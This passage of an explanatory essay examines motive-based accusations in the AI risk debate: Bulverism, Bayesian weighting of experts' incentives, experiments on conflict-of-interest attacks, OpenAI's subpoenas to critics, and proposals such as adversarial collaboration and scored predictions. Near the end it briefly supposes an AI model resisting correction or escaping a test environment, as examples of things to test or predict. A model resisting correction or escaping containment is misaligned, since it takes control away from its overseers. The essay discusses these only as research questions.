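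Doubtful details also spread. The claim of a six-week stay went from X into articles, and a quotation in which Jensen Huang supposedly called the thread "outlandish" circulated although paddo could find no original source for it. But there is little sign that falsehoods spread faster than corrections. Tenbarge and Goertzel both allowed within days that the stay might have been longer, so the conflicting account had already reached them, and nobody has established which figure is false.

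### What the visible posts leave out

These writers are not a representative sample of the thread's readers. Most people who believed Coxon or were indifferent wrote nothing about his motives, and the September polls suggest that they outnumbered the cynics. An article called *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* is also easier to find than one that only reports the resignation.

The replies on X could help show whether people drop an accusation when they learn something new, which a published article can't reveal about its author. Researchers could count how many replies accused Coxon of wanting money, and how many accused him of something else, in the hours before and after Axios reported the forgone shares. If accusations about money became rarer while the others held steady, people were probably responding to the evidence. If the others increased to replace them, the group-conflict explanation would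 fit better. The researchers would need to follow the same accounts over time, because the people who comment on a viral post on its second day may differ from those who comment in the first hour.

Coxon is also an unusual person to generalise from. He was young and unknown, had only just joined the company he denounced, and had a past that suspicious readers could easily dig up. The same test might give a different result for the 2023 resignation of Hinton, who left Google at the end of a long career and with an established reputation.

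## What accusations about motives do in a debate

If everything critics wrote about Jacob Coxon's past is true, readers have a reason to trust him less, but they know no more than before about how AI systems will behave.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is treating the origin of a belief as proof that the belief is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he imagined a snake seizing its own tail. The vision was not evidence for the structure, but benzene molecules are rings. Someone might likewise start worrying about AI because of films about robots and still be right.

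C. S. Lewis made fun of a common form of this mistake in a 1941 essay, which Futility Closet (2023) quotes. Lewis invented a boy named Ezekiel Bulver, whose father maintains that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. The claim is true, and Ezekiel's mother could have checked it by measuring a triangle, but she answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument", since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and then explain the error. Lewis called this habit Bulverism. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) lists pop psychologists and "twitter evangelists" among the people who do it today.

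Lewis did not object to explaining why people make mistakes, as long as someone had first shown that there was a mistake. A reader's comment at New Advent (2016) recalls his example of a man who thinks he has money in the bank. The man's belief may be wishful thinking, but others have to check his sums before they can say so.

That advice works when someone can check the sums. If the man keeps his accounts locked up, a friend deciding whether to lend him money can only ask how honest he is and how badly he wants the loan. Most people are in the friend's position when an expert warns them about AI. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) points out that a scientist's conflict of interest can be relevant to the scientist's claims, so mentioning it is not always a fallacy.

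### How much a motive should count

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a speaker's motive changes the strength of that evidence.

If 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, a listener who has not yet heard from anyone should put the chance that a particular one is dangerous at 10 percent. If an expert with nothing to gain examines them all and warns against 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the safe ones, the expert gives 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms. A technology that this expert warns against therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of being dangerous, or about 31 percent.

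Now suppose the expert's company profits from warnings, so he warns about 95 percent of the dangerous technologies and 80 percent of the safe ones. He gives 95 correct warnings and 720 false alarms, so the chance that a technology he warns about is dangerous is 95 in 815, or about 12 percent. The table adds two other experts. All the numbers are invented.

| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
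|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Gains by warning | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never silent |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7% |

A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, as it does for the expert who warns whatever the facts. The listener should then put the chance of danger at 10 percent, the same as before the warning. It should fall below that only if the expert is more likely to warn about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, and greed alone doesn't make people do that. So learning that a chief executive profits from frightening people is not a reason to conclude that AI must be safe.

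If the listener's 10 percent already includes some trust in the same chief executive's earlier warnings, discovering his motive should undo that part too, and belief may fall below 10 percent. It should fall only to where it would have been if he had never spoken.

The expert who loses by warning keeps quiet about most real dangers, but he is the most convincing of the four when he does speak. Whether a real person belongs in that row depends on what he gave up and what he got in return, which is why people argued about Coxon's forgone shares. Reassurance is likewise more convincing when it comes from someone who loses money by giving it.

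Two experts who have nothing to gain and reach their views independently would raise the listener's belief from 10 percent to 64 percent, but a second who merely repeats the first adds nothing. *If Anyone Builds It* cites Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". She had no AI company to promote, but if she formed her estimate by listening to AI researchers, it adds little to theirs.

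All this concerns experts who ask people to take their word for something. If an expert provides an argument or a test that others can check, the expert's motive stops mattering once they have checked it. So the publicity Anthropic got from its attack on HAWK is no reason to doubt the attack.

### What people use accusations for

An accusation about motives can let a listener skip the technical argument. A week after *Nature* published its 2023 editorial against talk of AI doomsday, the Washington Post ran an article about the worry among students at Stanford and other elite universities. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the newspaper quoted critics who said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". A reader who accepts this has no need to find out what the students think a machine might do, or why. The article also described the risk as purely hypothetical and derived from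 thought experiments. A student could answer that objection with evidence from tests of AI systems, but would find it much harder to answer someone who has decided that the students belong to a religion.

People also use accusations to mark who belongs to their camp. In 2009 somebody leaked the emails of several climate scientists. Barnes and colleagues say the emails showed scientists making personal attacks on their peers, and cite a 2012 paper by Souder and Qureshi that treats such attacks as "boundary work", the effort to settle who counts as a proper scientist. The scientists were writing to colleagues who mostly agreed with them, so they can hardly have meant to persuade the people they insulted. David Sacks did something similar in public when he treated Reid Hoffman's praise as proof of what Anthropic was.

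Critics of the AI industry sometimes use accusations about motives to turn the conversation towards present harms. At RightsCon, a human rights conference, in June 2023, Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had gone from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. In a 2024 blog post, the philosopher David Thorstad accused politicians of using talk of existential risk to draw attention away from their failure to deal with AI's current problems. Critics can also change the subject without alleging a motive. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, as Swoboda and colleagues summarise her, asked people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

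Sometimes an accusation exposes a real conflict of interest. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* describes how the Portman Group, a British drinks industry body, tried to pay five academics large fees to write anonymous critiques of a World Health Organization summary of the evidence on alcohol policy. A whistle-blower revealed the offer. Some of the criticisms could have been correct, but readers would have taken them for the unprompted opinions of independent scholars. In the AI debate, the New York Times gave readers similar information when it reported that Sacks still held technology investments while advising the White House.

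### How attacks on motives change belief

Barnes and colleagues tested how attacks on scientists affect belief in their claims, first with 439 college students and then with 199 American adults. Participants read short claims about unfamiliar or invented subjects in medicine, energy or climate. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Half of the claims came with a criticism, such as that Martinez's study had no control group, that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for more than eight years, or that his colleagues considered him sloppy. Participants then rated how much they favoured the claim itself on a six-point scale.

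| Criticism | Fall in support among students | Fall in support among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

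Alleging a conflict of interest did about as much damage as alleging a flaw in the study. The differences between the first four criticisms were too small to be reliable, and the two attacks on competence had no clear effect. If people react to AI warnings in the same way, "he has shares to sell" will hurt someone warning about AI far more than "he is only a junior researcher". Barnes and colleagues mention that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine, so people can use the tactic whether their case is good or bad.

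The participants may have responded sensibly to the accusation about motives. They knew nothing about foot powder except what Martinez said. A paid scientist and a study without a control group both give a reader little reason to believe the claim, so belief should fall by a similar amount in each case. It would be a mistake to reject a visibly sound study because its author was paid, but the researchers did not test that. The participants also had no settled opinions, whereas people who already have a view of AI may accept or reject an accusation according to that view.

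People seem to notice conflicts of interest much less when nobody accuses anyone of having them. In three experiments, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*) showed people 16 brief news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In half of the articles, the critic had a stake, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Among 105 psychology students, belief in the original claim was slightly higher when the critic had a stake (6.06 out of 10, compared with 5.67). In an international sample of 110 people and an Australian sample of 105, the critic's stake made no clear difference to belief.

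The Australians rated critics with a stake as less trustworthy than the others, at 3.96 out of 10 compared with 4.95, but they apparently didn't take this into account when they judged the claim. A reader might similarly distrust a technology executive who calls AI safe and still feel reassured.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms includes a testable factual claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT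 rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who read them thought AI was slightly more capable of causing those harms too.

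In the second experiment, however, the catastrophic headlines lowered people's ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10. This effect fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. It did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

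*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It argues that reading five headlines is a weak imitation of years of news coverage, and that less money may be spent on addressing bias even if people keep worrying about it.

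Swoboda and colleagues looked at some of those institutions and concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Google searches suggested that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and AI ethics organisations were still receiving money. The researchers acknowledged some real trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that a waste of effort.

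One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His affiliation matters more for the paper's overall verdict than for its claims about which bills the governor signed. Anyone can look up the bills, but the verdict depends on which examples the authors chose to weigh.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI used the courts to look into its critics' motives. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, as part of that dispute after criticising OpenAI. The company suggested that the groups had some connection with Musk.

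Encode, a group with three full-time staff, had worked on California's AI safety law SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August, a sheriff's deputy brought its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described subpoenas as a routine part of any lawsuit and said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded the advocacy groups and whether those funders owned stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

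It was reasonable to ask about Musk. He was OpenAI's rival and its opponent in court, and Encode had taken his side in the case, so money from him would have been relevant to how much weight Encode's opinion deserved. But the demands went much further. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reproduces all nine that Kwon published. One was for documents on any donations from Musk, which would have answered the question. Another was for all of Encode's funding sources, and another was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

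Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and that the firm delivering the subpoena had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. The point about negotiation is plausible, but it doesn't explain how an AI safety bill was relevant to a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure. Tyler Johnston, whose group, the Midas Project, had not joined Musk's case, said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk funded him. The demand his group received also covered its communications about OpenAI's restructuring, though it left out SB 53.

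OpenAI had little evidence for its suspicion. The chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, and OpenAI took this as a sign of a link to Musk, who runs Tesla. The elderly couple who owned the house told the San Francisco Standard that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Gizmodo reports that on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to "reveal themselves". Encode and the other groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

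In late August, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for now, from gathering more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling left open whether Musk had hidden allies. But even proof that he paid for every one of these groups would not have shown that the restructuring was a good idea.

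### Keeping quiet

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law that autumn, but Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He waited until the governor had signed the bill before describing it in full, because he did not want to distract from the law. Johnston thought the demand might have worked on him if he had been less experienced or easier to intimidate. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later listed the subpoenas among the things that unsettled nonprofit leaders about OpenAI.

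Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's tactics did not look good and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but argued that abuses of power grow from small, borderline choices that nobody resists. His remark about his career suggests that researchers at AI companies think carefully before they object. However, Achiam feared what his employer might do, not that strangers might call him a fraud.

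Geoffrey Hinton left Google for a similar reason, to be free to criticise. In 2024, OpenAI whistle-blowers complained to the US financial regulator that restrictive agreements kept employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. These cases are good evidence that employment keeps people quiet, but they are little help in judging whether accusations of greed or attention-seeking do too.

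The best evidence on accusations comes from psychology. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* suggests that personal attacks make scientific disputes needlessly hostile and may add to professors' fear of social punishment. The paper does not measure these effects, and AI researchers may be braver or more cautious than psychologists. Self-censorship is also hard to measure because it leaves little record.

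If accusations do frighten people into silence, listeners who don't know this will find the silence more reassuring than they should. Suppose fear of abuse makes the expert who has nothing to gain half as likely to speak, so that he warns of 40 percent of real dangers and 10 percent of false ones. A warning from him still raises belief in the danger to 31 percent. His silence should now lower it only to about 7 percent, but a listener who doesn't know he is afraid will lower it to 3, as before.

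### How to rely less on guesses about motives

Disclosing Encode's funding would have removed part of OpenAI's complaint. Kwon objected that Encode had not fully disclosed its backers, and a public list would have shown whether Musk was among them without a deputy serving anyone a subpoena. But donors to a small group that annoys powerful companies may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Readers may also overlook what people disclose. In the experiments by van Antwerpen and colleagues, the article stated the critic's stake, but most participants made little use of it. A newspaper that quotes an AI investor could explain what he stands to gain instead of just printing his job title.

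Outside evaluation lets people trust a result without trusting the company that benefits from it. Kwon said OpenAI was one of the few companies whose models had been tested by government AI institutes in both the United States and Britain. Calvin alleges that OpenAI asked California's governor to exempt companies that do such work with the federal government from all of SB 53's requirements. If he is right, OpenAI was trying to use federal testing to avoid state requirements. Evaluators are most useful when they can choose their own tests and publish results the company dislikes.

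Opponents can also study a question together, and the paper on psychology professors recommends adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study jointly. A critic such as Gary Marcus and a researcher who warns about AI risk, such as Evan Hubinger, could agree in advance on what behavior in a test would count as a model resisting correction. Neither could then easily dismiss the result as the work of a salesman or a crank.

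Dated predictions work similarly. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, so a suspicious reader can check whether they reported only the convenient ones. Anthropic's estimate of its lead with Mythos was specific enough for people to see within weeks that it was wrong.

Predictions of extinction are harder to use. If Hubinger says there is a chance of just over 10 percent within a decade and everyone survives, he may still have been right. He and his critics would have to make many smaller predictions, such as whether a model will escape from a test environment by a certain date. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80 percent to an event that occurred gets a penalty of 0.04, and someone who gave it 20 percent gets 0.64. After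 a few dozen predictions, people who exaggerate the danger to sell shares or play it down to protect them would have worse scores. A good record on next year's models would be better evidence of someone's judgement about extinction than a list of their investments, though it would not guarantee that their judgement is good.
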